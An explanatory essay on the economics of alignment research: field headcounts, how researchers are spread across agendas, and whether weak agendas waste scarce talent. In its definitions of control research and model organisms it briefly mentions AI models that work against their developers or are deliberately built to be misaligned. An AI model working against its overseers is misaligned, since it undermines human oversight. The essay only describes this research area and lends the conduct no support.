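# The opportunity cost of alignment researchers' time

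## Who works on alignment, and what it means to be short of people

The opportunity cost of alignment researchers' time is the value of what they would have achieved in their best alternative work. Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their builders and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than those people. It is part of the wider field of AI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, describes that field as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Headcounts usually cover technical AI safety as a whole, because few organisations separate alignment from the rest.

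The alignment field is small, and its researchers disagree about which lines of work deserve effort. Some argue that a poor line of work harms the field mainly by taking up skilled people's time, and only secondarily by using up money. To judge that argument, readers need to know who the researchers are and understand a few terms from economics.

### Research agendas

Alignment researchers sort their work into agendas, each with its own problem, methods and some reason to think that success would help. In interpretability, researchers look inside a neural network and try to work out what it is computing. Researchers in agent foundations mostly use mathematics to study what it means for anything to have goals and make decisions. Researchers in control assume a model may be working against them and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway.

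Arb Research tracks about 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology*, papers can form an agenda if they have similar methods, similar aims, or a common circle of leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are far more unified than others. The "circuits" research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is close to a single project. "Iterative alignment", which adjusts models by optimising their outputs, is enormous and has no leader.

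A team's work can also change while its label stays the same. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported a substantial shift over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now spends more of its time detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of incidents. Arb Research lists this practical work separately, as *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), but a headcount by label would not show the change.

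An agenda is weak if one more researcher working on it would raise the chance of aligned AI by relatively little, and strong if one more would raise it by a relatively large amount. Calling an agenda weak or strong is always somebody's judgement.

### Employers and funders

Alignment researchers work for AI companies, universities, nonprofits, start-ups and government institutes. The companies pay their researchers out of investment and sales. Arb Research lists safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that work on interpretability, the supervision of very capable models and control, among many other areas. Safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five developers Arb reviews. Outside the companies, much of the money comes from foundations, especially Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

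Unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, draws on most of these sources at once. Arb Research lists the funders of this work as Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian government institutes for AI safety, and companies such as Microsoft and Google. Together they support an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers.

It matters who pays, because nobody can reassign the whole field. A foundation that loses faith in an agenda can stop its grants to a nonprofit, but it has no say over a team inside a company, and a professor with a permanent post can keep working on it anyway.

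### Opportunity cost, and the two kinds of shortage

Suppose a carpenter spends a Saturday mending her own fence with $40 of timber, and turns down two jobs for that day, one paying $300 and the other $200. The opportunity cost of her Saturday is $300, the value of the best alternative she gave up. The $200 isn't added because she could have taken only one of the jobs. The fence cost her $340 in all, most of it in lost pay. People who worry about weak research agendas think the same is true of research, where the grant money is a smaller cost than the other work the researcher could have done that year. That opportunity cost is harder to estimate than the carpenter's, because nobody quotes a price for what the researcher would have done instead.

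The natural unit for measuring researchers' time is the researcher-year, or one full-time researcher working for one year. Headcounts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one.

The value of a researcher-year depends on marginal output, meaning what one more researcher adds to an agenda. If *n* researchers produce results worth *V(n)* in a year, the average per researcher is *V(n)/n*, while a newcomer's marginal output is *V(n+1) − V(n)*, which can be very different. Suppose ten researchers produce 20 units and eleven would produce 20.5, because the ten have already taken the promising problems. The average is 2, but the newcomer adds only 0.5. A newcomer may therefore add little to an agenda with a good record and a lot to one with few researchers and no record.

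A field is talent-constrained if one more suitable person would add more than the money it takes to employ one. It is funding-constrained if suitable people and projects go unfunded, so that more money would add more than more applicants. A nonprofit that has the money for a salary but has failed to fill the post for a year is short of talent. One that has found three people it wants to hire but cannot pay any of them is short of money. Both situations can occur at the same time, so a claim about "the field" may be true of only part of it.

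"Short of talent" can mean that few people apply, that hundreds apply but hardly any are good enough to hire, or that there are plenty of able juniors but nobody has time to supervise them. The last can happen even while training fellowships produce many graduates. At MATS, a well-known training fellowship, one or more mentors lead each "stream" of fellows, and each stream follows a research agenda, so a newcomer can join only an agenda that a mentor is offering to teach.

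These shortages call for different remedies. Advertising brings in more applicants, but it doesn't add supervisors. Closing a weak research agenda eases the shortage of supervisors if it frees experienced researchers who agree to supervise other work, but if it frees recent graduates, more people will need supervisors.

### How many researchers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed public headcount. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. He listed 70 technical safety organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 FTEs between them. In the curve that best fits his data, the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year, doubling in a little under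 four years.

The 604 include 90 at four large AI companies (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5), about 130 in university groups, and 50 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. More than half work at nonprofits and start-ups.

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time-equivalent staff. One reader noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit, was listed twice, with 10 in one row and 40 in the other. It is now listed once, with 30.

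Most objections to McAleese's count were that it was too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. McAleese answered that he had included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and granted that many other company staff may do some safety work. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents, where McAleese had 10. The same researcher pointed out that the count missed academics who do safety research without calling it that, as well as many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and used them as a proxy for the field.

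The size of the company shortfall depends on what counts as alignment. Arb Research puts the number of people working on iterative alignment, in the teams that turn a raw model into a usable one, at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". Including them would nearly double the technical field. But a company would need most of these people even if it had no worries about misalignment, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and it is doubtful that other agendas could recruit them.

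Another reader argued that the current estimate is probably 50% to 100% too low, if each revision finds people whom earlier estimates missed. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised the figure for that year to more than 100. Part of the rise does come from organisations missing from the older list, but part comes from a change in his model, which weakens the argument. The old model started each organisation at one FTE and let it grow steadily. The new one gives each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. A simple doubling from 300 to 600 in three years would be growth of 26% a year, though this overstates growth if the 2022 list was incomplete.

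Nobody appears to have published a newer count of a similar kind. Arb Research also puts growth at around 20% a year in its *Methodology*, but shows no calculation. If McAleese's 21% growth rate held after September 2025, his narrow definition would cover about 770 technical FTEs in December 2026. The field is small even by the generous estimates. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which counted papers, likewise found in *The state of global AI safety research* that safety research was growing fast but was still "a drop in the bucket" of AI research.

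### How the researchers are spread

McAleese gave every organisation a label for its type of research. Adding up the active organisations under each label gives a very uneven distribution.

| Label | FTEs, September 2025 | Share of technical total |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | 100 | 17% |
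| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| All other labels | 41 | 7% |

Of the eight people in agent foundations, five work at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a group of ten, but McAleese marks that group as closed in 2024 and now lists the institute among the advocacy groups.

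These figures are rough because each organisation has a single label, whatever its staff work on. All 40 of Anthropic's people count as interpretability researchers, although Arb Research lists separate Anthropic teams for control, alignment evaluations and several other things. All 30 of Google DeepMind's people are under "miscellaneous", although it also has an interpretability team. The interpretability total could therefore be too high or too low. The total for control is almost certainly too low, because it counts only two small nonprofits, leaving out the control researchers at the big companies and the UK institute. The "miscellaneous" label doesn't show which agendas the 31% under it work on.

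Fellowship projects also show where newcomers get their training. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg pooled the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and tagged each entry by theme. Garg treats every project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. Tags handle overlap better than single labels do. SPAR, which offered 137 projects in spring 2026, lists one from Dawn Song's group at Berkeley under alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, whereas McAleese puts the same group under "miscellaneous". Because a project can have several tags, the tallies by theme add up to more than the number of projects. They also count openings for trainees, some of them far from alignment (one SPAR project is about screening orders for synthetic DNA), so they cannot replace a count of staff.

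The size of an agenda matters a good deal to the argument about weak agendas, because closing one frees only the people working on it. If all three active agent foundations organisations shut tomorrow, and everyone in them moved to a stronger agenda without losing productivity, the other agendas would gain eight FTEs, about 1.3% of the technical field. The field grows by that much in a little over three weeks at its rate of 21% a year. Many agendas are probably about this small, since McAleese's 604 people, divided among the roughly 70 agendas that Arb Research tracks, average fewer than nine per agenda.

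Anyone who thinks a tiny agenda does the field serious harm by taking researchers away from other work must therefore believe either that those researchers are exceptional or that the agenda will attract many more. By contrast, if a tenth of the people under "interpretability" changed course, twelve researchers would move, 50% more than the total number in agent foundations.

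## The argument that weak agendas cost people more than money

People who worry about weak agendas often have a large one in mind. Interpretability employs about a fifth of the technical researchers in McAleese's count, and several prominent researchers, one of whom leads such work, think it has drawn too many people. They seldom write their reasoning out in full, but in its strongest form it has four premises:

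1. Capable alignment researchers are scarce, and nobody can produce many more of them quickly.
2. Money is easier to increase. A foundation can double a budget in a year, while a good researcher takes years to develop.
3. The people on a weak agenda would otherwise work on a stronger one.
4. One more researcher adds much more to the stronger agenda than to the weak one.

If all four are true, a grant to a weak agenda costs the field more than it appears to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundation pays $150,000 for a researcher-year on an agenda where the year's work is worth $100,000 to the field. The foundation appears to have lost $50,000, which it might accept for the sake of a long shot. But if the same person would otherwise have spent the year on a stronger agenda, at the same salary, doing work worth $600,000, the field has lost the $500,000 difference in output, ten times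 the apparent loss. The salary doesn't affect this comparison because the field pays it either way.

Each premise matters to that result. If the researcher would otherwise have written software for a bank, premise 3 is false and the loss falls back to $50,000. If the stronger agenda already has so many people that one more would add only $120,000, premise 4 is false and the loss is $20,000. If premises 1 and 2 are false because good applicants are queuing for posts that nobody can pay for, the field still loses $500,000, but it does so by wasting money rather than a person. Freeing this researcher would add nothing, since the stronger agenda could already fill its places from the queue, but the $150,000 would hire somebody in the queue to do $600,000 worth of work.

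Most objections to the argument target a single premise. Some critics dispute the scarcity in premise 1, pointing to the growing number of fellowship graduates or to AI systems that can do research themselves. Others dispute premise 2, saying that good projects go unfunded. Premise 3 attracts the most practical doubts: specialists may do worse outside their specialism, some would leave the field, and others would only take a place that somebody else would have filled. Critics of premise 4 argue that nobody can reliably tell which agendas are strong, or that a field unsure of what will work should spread its people across many approaches.

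### When money raises pay instead of output

Economists have studied the first two premises in a much larger setting. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) asked what happens when the US government spends more on research and development (R&D). Goolsbee pointed out that most such spending is salaries, so if the number of scientists responds only slowly to demand, part of any increase must go to paying the same people more.

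He tested this using scientific workers' wage data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Pay rose significantly with government R&D spending, especially in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article by the journalist Virginia Postrel. That contrast makes it harder to attribute the result to a general rise in engineers' pay.

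Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, about a quarter to a third of the research that the government seemed to be buying was really higher pay. The extra spending also hurt employers who received none of it. A computer manufacturer with no federal contract still had to match the new salaries of electrical engineers, so it could afford less research of its own.

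The same mechanism could make a weak agenda costly even if none of its researchers would ever switch to another, because generous grants for it would push up the salaries that stronger agendas have to offer. But the parallel with alignment is loose. Goolsbee studied whole professions in one country, where the government was an enormous customer and new physicists took many years to train. Over a longer period, higher pay should also attract more students and shrink the effect. Alignment has well under a thousand researchers by the narrow count and can recruit from machine learning, which is vastly bigger. Foundations don't set the top salaries either, since they compete with AI companies. The field grows by a fifth each year, so it can plainly find more people of some kind.

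So the scarcity in premise 1 must be a scarcity of *good* researchers, and above all of research taste, meaning skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing. In a LessWrong discussion that began in May 2026 with a post in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a commenter called yams, who has spent a good deal of time around grantmaking, wanted the same 10 to 20 people to assess ambitious proposals and also to be "doing everything" else, because so few people have the taste for it. yams thought the MATS fellowship had tried to teach taste with mixed results. Another participant said it had failed because there was no good way to tell whether the fellows' taste was improving. Both doubted that taste acquired in other sciences carries over to alignment.

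The same discussion suggested that money was easier to find. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants that it had made over the past year for more ambitious safety research, and said that it wanted to spend more. This fits premises 1 and 2, although it is one funder's recollection about one kind of work. Against them, Braun said that leading interpretability researchers receive far fewer requests to assess funding proposals than they could handle. If so, judgement is scarce partly because people don't ask for it, which funders could fix without waiting for anyone to acquire taste.

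### Too many people in interpretability

Braun had started the discussion by thanking researchers who took risks on ambitious directions that did not pay off, or have not yet. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on control, wanted to thank only those whose directions had been worth trying on the evidence of the time. He would have left out mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to its internal parts. He thought it was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of the opportunity cost of the people who worked on it.

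His other complaint was that the field's air of ambition had made the research itself substantially worse. He did not complain about the money. He wished interpretability researchers had turned to practical uses earlier, or had been much more careful in their claims about progress towards their larger goals. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, had tried what it tried, but he could not think of any ambitious direction he wanted the safety community to reward more.

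Shlegeris wrote only a few sentences and didn't estimate what the interpretability researchers would have done otherwise. He assumed premises 3 and 4, that they would have done other safety work and that it would have been better. He was also talking about the past, and the largest teams have since moved in the direction he wanted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress, and argued that more researchers should do the same on the margin. A year later Lindsey reported a comparable change at Anthropic. If Shlegeris is right about which work is better, these teams have recovered some of the opportunity cost without anyone changing jobs.

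Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had already made a milder version of the complaint. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, he said that anyone trying to allocate researchers efficiently should expect mechanistic interpretability to have more than its share of them. He called it "a bit of a nerd snipe", slang for a puzzle so appealing to technical people that they work on it whether or not it matters. The field also has better tutorials and is easier to enter than newer areas such as control or model organisms, in which researchers deliberately build misaligned models to study them. Wiblin, the interviewer, summed up Nanda's view as "probably too popular relative to other alignment research" and added that the field also attracts beginners because they need less computing power than in most machine learning.

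These are reasons to expect too many people in the research even if it is good, because newcomers choose it for features that have little to do with what one more person would add. Nanda doubted that the expected value of joining had fallen much. He had given up hope of understanding models completely and thought too much of the field was still pursuing that goal, though he wanted some people to continue. But he had become more optimistic about modest, useful projects, and he wanted more talented people in every area of AI safety, including his own.

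He also raised what may be the most serious doubt about premise 3. He said that people in AI safety assume researchers are far more interchangeable between subfields than they are. Nanda thought he would be much less effective in any subfield but his own, partly because he is motivated by quick experimental results, which not every subfield offers. He worried most about outstanding researchers. Some are driven and flexible enough to succeed almost anywhere, but others are excellent because their particular subfield suits them, and it is hard to know how much of that excellence they would keep if they moved.

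Nanda advised people who are indifferent between subfields to choose a more neglected one. He was pleased that Cody Rushing, whom he had mentored at MATS, had gone to work full time on control at Redwood Research. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) described leaving for more empirical safety work because of a greater interest in high-level questions, such as what a model's goals are, than in how it stores a particular fact. We can learn little from two people who were happy to move about how those who stayed would do elsewhere. On Nanda's account, the argument should apply best to people who have not yet specialised and worst to the experts whose time is most valuable.

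### The same reasoning aimed at different agendas

John Wentworth, a theorist, also believes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong things, but he objects to different work. In his postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compares the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks most researchers choose problems where progress is easy over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

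Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's answers to reflect the information it has learned. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. He has some toy results after the same few months, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has results, but it is very hard to measure whether they make anyone safer. Over hundreds of careers, this process fills the field with researchers like Bob.

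Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third researcher, Carol, glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier within seconds. She justifies this afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier version is a useful step or that future AI systems will handle the rest. Wentworth thinks there is little point in arguing with her justification, since she will find another.

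He assumes that most research is misdirected, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and admits that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. The story of Alice and Bob therefore explains how a field could go wrong without anybody noticing, but it is weak evidence that this field has.

Shlegeris and Wentworth both think that many able people are working on the wrong research, but they have nearly opposite views about what those people should do instead. Shlegeris finds LessWrong's readers too credulous about novel, ambitious research, and wishes that interpretability had become practical sooner. Wentworth thinks the field has too much practical work with quick results. Others have used the same reasoning to defend ambitious work. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano explained why he was passing up many other options to lead the group's theoretical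 research, and said that the safety community undervalues such work. Braun thinks some ambitious bets are worth making, including some mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has presented interpretability as an urgent opportunity because researchers might succeed at it before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

All of these people could accept premises 1 to 3 and still disagree about which agendas belong on either side of premise 4. The argument therefore doesn't help identify weak agendas. Someone who already has a view on which agendas are weak can use it to work out how much is at stake, but someone whose view is wrong will use it to move good researchers to worse work, and the loss per person will be just as large.

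Wentworth's version also fits awkwardly with premise 3. He blames the field's recruiting, which for some years relied on university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks a person needs roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist to make any headway on the hard problems. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

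This is a strong statement of premise 1, but if it is true, most of the researchers who now work on easier problems could not do the work that Wentworth values. Moving them to the hard problems would produce almost no progress there, so by that measure their opportunity cost is close to zero. He therefore proposes recruiting physicists and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. On this view, misdirected researchers do harm mainly through their effect on everyone else.

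### Mentors, newcomers and standards

A weak agenda affects people outside it partly by using up supervision. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a subfield is often limited by how fast teams can grow and how many people mentors can take on, rather than by interest from newcomers. He was taking about eight MATS fellows every six months, or sixteen a year. McAleese's growth rate of 21% implies that the whole technical field was gaining around 127 people a year, so Nanda was training the equivalent of an eighth of its growth. Some of those fellows will leave safety research and others would have got in without him, but the comparison gives an idea of one busy mentor's influence. A senior researcher on a weak agenda may therefore do more damage by training others in it than by working on it.

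How much a weak agenda sets fellows back depends on what they learn. Nanda warned that it is very easy to study only mechanistic interpretability, conclude that it is wonderful, and never consider anything else. A popular agenda can also keep growing because more researchers write more tutorials, which bring in more beginners. If fellowship projects are bets, as Garg describes them, mentors on a weak agenda are betting with other people's early careers. But Nanda also thought that someone struggling to get into any part of the field might do well to learn some interpretability, since it takes few resources to start and teaches technical skills. Rushing's move to control suggests that training in one agenda can still be useful in another.

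Wentworth worries most that weak agendas change what researchers count as success. He made this argument in an online exchange about government funding for alignment, using cancer research as his example. Suppose that politicians spend heavily on fighting cancer without knowing which projects are good. Based on a chart of clinical trial success rates, Wentworth thought it plausible that cutting cancer funding to a tenth would only bring success rates up to those in other areas of medicine, leaving the benefits about the same. He considered the effect on researchers' judgement worse. Ideas spread through a field according to what its median researcher finds convincing. The best psychologists knew enough statistics to spot a bad study, but the median psychologist did not, and results that nobody could replicate became famous. If most people in a field are doing useless work, they will come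 to define success in a way that protects that work.

The cancer figure is a guess from a chart, and Wentworth himself noted that the chart does not show that most cancer research is useless. Psychology is the better example, because other researchers repeated many of the studies and failed to get the same results. Ineffective work is harder to detect in alignment than in either field. Clinical trials eventually expose a treatment that doesn't work, but there is no comparable test of whether a method would keep a much more capable AI system under control.

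Critics in the same exchange pointed out that machine learning still makes progress despite being enormous and receiving a great deal of public money. They attributed this progress to quick experiments and to conferences that reject about three-quarters of submissions, and thought that interpretability and other experimental alignment work would benefit in the same way. Wentworth answered that the most dangerous failures give no early warning, so a field that rewards quick feedback will neglect them. His reply is persuasive about the overall mix of research, but less so as evidence that standards within interpretability would decay, since experiments can expose bad work there even if they cannot show that the work matters.

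Standards can also drift in the direction that Shlegeris and Nanda recommend. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that researchers in practical interpretability may come to count only improved scores as progress. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than methods that look only at its outputs, and researchers compare the two. Projects survive if they win this comparison, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay's example is a recent method for explaining a model's internal activity. The method's developers acknowledge that it is itself a black box, so nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given explanation.

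An agenda's size matters much more for this kind of damage than for the loss of its researchers' own output. Wentworth accepts that a little bad research mostly does no harm as long as competent people can get on with their work. Problems start when competent people struggle to find one another, when most newcomers train on bad projects, or when a funder who consults a random expert will usually get bad advice. An agenda with a fifth of the field in it could cause these problems, while one with eight people is unlikely to, however weak it is. Moving a few of the larger agenda's best researchers elsewhere would leave its newcomers with worse teachers and the same standards.

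## The arguments for leaving researchers where they are

Moving people also achieves little if they cannot speed up the agenda they join. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in anything like a quarter of the time. He was talking about people who have their own vision of the problem and the drive to pursue it, each of whom sets off in a new direction. In his view, Paul Christiano's research does not help Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy each opened another path without speeding up the earlier ones. He thought assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such person about twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and all of them failed.

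If Soares is right, premise 4 is doubtful, because one more researcher adds little even to a strong agenda. If Kosoy had joined Christiano, the field would have lost one path and barely sped up the other. The argument about weak agendas depends heavily on the ten or twenty people with rare research taste, who on his account would add the least by joining someone else's project.

In his deliberately crude illustration, every vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so adding visionaries would not bring the date forward. Readers objected that this depends on every path taking exactly 30 years. If each path instead takes a random time averaging 30 years, with the same chance of success in every year, then the first of *n* independent paths succeeds after about 30/*n* years, just as if everyone had worked together. A compromise seems more realistic, in which each path needs 10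 years of groundwork and then a random wait averaging 20. One researcher then takes 30 years on average, the first of five takes 14, and the first of twenty takes 11. More paths help a lot at first and then hardly at all, because every path still needs the 10 years of groundwork.

In these models, every path leads somewhere. Several readers thought that most lead nowhere. If so, trying more paths raises the chance that somebody is on a good one, which is again a reason to let people wander.

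But Soares's evidence comes from a few people known mainly for theory, and he explicitly excluded those doing incremental work, who make up most of the field. An engineer who builds tests for one agenda can probably build them for another. One reader also blamed the culture of LessWrong for the failure to stack, because reinventing an idea there is more fun and earns more approval than building on someone else's. Academic journals force their authors to build on earlier work. If the reader is right, some researchers fail to stack out of habit, which a funder could change.

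### Research that takes years in sequence

Soares also distinguishes work that many people can do at once from work that must be done in sequence. In another toy example, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Nine hundred of them divide into independent five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining hundred form four blocks of 25 years each, and extra people cannot shorten a block. If advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the 25-year blocks, even if it gets all 900 years of the divisible work done.

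Soares was arguing against research that advances AI capabilities along with alignment, but his distinction between parallel and serial work is also relevant to careers. Observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work. Theoretical work that needs new concepts is mostly serial, and Soares thinks it can take a new generation of researchers who learned the half-right ideas early and are young enough to replace those ideas. Someone eight years into such a problem is hard to replace. If a successor has to start again, the field loses eight years that a bigger team cannot make up.

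The same reasoning limits what a strong agenda can gain from new researchers. If twelve interpretability researchers moved to agent foundations, they would more than double its staff but would not finish a 25-year block of serial work any sooner. They could be useful almost immediately in testing models, but Soares does not think such work is the bottleneck. So anyone who accepts his view should expect little from reallocation in either direction, apart from starting a few more people on new serial paths.

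Serial work is only worth protecting if there is time to finish it. Soares thought advanced AI would more likely than not arrive in less than "decades", but he planned for a longer wait because he expected more time in the cases where things go well. One reader argued instead that if alignment needs that much conceptual work, humanity is probably doomed anyway, so researchers should bet that Soares is wrong and that experiments on current systems will be enough. For anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years, this argument is strong and justifies moving theorists whose work needs decades more. It is weaker against theory that might produce results sooner.

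### People who chose their agenda

Premise 3 is that people on a weak agenda would otherwise work on a stronger one. Some would rather leave the field than switch, and others would switch but work without much enthusiasm. Nanda doubted his own usefulness outside interpretability partly for this reason.

An experiment with students gives the worry some support. In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023) divided 939 students on a start-up course at a German university into 310 teams. Some teams chose their business idea, some chose their members, some chose both, and the rest had both assigned at random. After 11 weeks, investors and experienced entrepreneurs judged their pitches. Choosing an idea improved the results, partly because the idea suited the team's interests better, and helped more than choosing members did.

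But the teams that chose both their members and their ideas did no better than those that chose neither. Boss and colleagues suspect that they grew overconfident and complacent too early. A research nonprofit whose founders chose both one another and the agenda resembles those teams more than the successful ones. The experiment also didn't show whether anyone would quit rather than switch ideas, and the students had much less invested in their ideas than a researcher has after five years.

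Some researchers would probably quit rather than change topics. Braun guesses that Steven Byrnes, for example, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety work at an AI company. People who turn down that much money care a good deal about their topic, so a foundation that stops funding it cannot assume they will move to the topic it prefers.

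The risk that researchers will leave the field is a stronger objection to moving them when the gap between the agendas is small. In the invented example used earlier, a year's work was worth $100,000 on the weak agenda and $600,000 on the strong one. Ten people on the weak agenda produce $1 million a year. If it closes and only two of them move to the strong agenda, those two produce $1.2 million, so the field gains even if the other eight leave. If the movers are unhappy and work half as well, four have to move for the field to gain. But if a year on the stronger agenda is worth $150,000, seven of the ten must move and work at full productivity for the field to avoid a loss.

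Scientists also adapt their research to suit funders. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a quick-funding scheme. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. They had stayed in science despite working on something other than their first choice, though the survey could not include anyone who had already left.

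Many newcomers to alignment have not chosen their agenda in the sense this objection requires. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone at MATS about a grant, explains that MATS picks fellows according to what mentors want rather than for their original research ideas. PIBBSS, another fellowship, helps experienced academics from outside computer science develop new approaches to AI safety. A PIBBSS fellow may well have entered the field to pursue one idea, but a MATS fellow who joined an interpretability stream because that mentor made an offer might have been just as happy working on control. The philosopher Marco Viola reaches a similar practical conclusion about science in general in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (2015), which examines how hard it is to move scientists from one method to another and stresses well-planned training instead.

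### Ambitious work that fails

An agenda that produced nothing may still have been the best use of its researchers' time. A project with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 is worth 5 on average, more than a safe project worth 3, but it fails nineteen times out of twenty, and anyone who looks only at results will call it weak. Braun's post, which Shlegeris objected to, argues for celebrating people whose ambitious safety research has not worked, and this is the most defensible part of its case.

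Braun later said that he had run together two overlapping groups. People in the first give up high pay and outside credibility for research they believe in, whether ambitious or incremental. People in the second attack fundamental problems, where success would greatly improve our ability to control or guide AI. He thought nobody would dispute thanking the first group. Thanking the second is contentious because it depends on how much ambitious work is worth compared with incremental work, and he suspected he saw a bigger difference than Shlegeris did. His examples of ambitious work were some mechanistic interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Byrnes's research. He did not count small improvements to existing interpretability tools.

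Braun believes that both jobs and funding push people away from ambitious research agendas. AI companies pay well for help with their immediate problems. Funders struggle to assess proposals that have no short-term milestones and often come from people without an obvious track record. He thinks this is probably true of every research field, and he does not claim that AI safety grantmakers could easily fix it. If he is right, ambitious agendas already have too few researchers, and moving more of them to other work would make the shortage worse.

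Others in the discussion accepted the point about jobs but disputed the one about funding. Nadeau's $40 million of Coefficient Giving grants went to people using mathematical methods to seek stronger guarantees of safety. He noted that this was more than the organisation had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024, and offered it as a rough limit on how much funders could be discouraging ambition.

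The evidence from medicine that funders punish risk is much better. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 grant periods at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants won renewal. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant's papers were either hits or failures and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. On the first measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were about a fifth less likely to win renewal than the safest tenth. Scientists who had moved furthest from their previous research were about 15% less likely to win renewal than those who had moved least. If funders penalise changes of direction, researchers have a reason to stay on weak agendas, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to leave.

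Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that the NIH penalizes risk too heavily, partly because the riskier grants that won renewal produced papers that patents cited more often. They acknowledge that some penalty may be sensible, because scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. The data show an association between risk and rejection but cannot prove that risk caused the rejections.

A different comparison suggests that scientists do better work when their funders are patient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which have short review cycles and set deliverables. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more inclined to explore new topics. The study included only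 73 Hughes scientists, against comparison groups of 393 and 92, according to MIT News. According to the blog Nintil, the effect may be too large to be true, and the approach probably would not work beyond a narrow elite.

An ambitious project can still be a bad bet, even if funders are too cautious. One participant in Braun's thread thought trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting directions they don't yet know how to scale up. Another pointed out that the median safety researcher is probably new to AI safety and may be new to research too, in which case more ambition would be a mistake. Braun largely agreed about newcomers, and encouraged them to do narrow work as long as they know why they are doing it.

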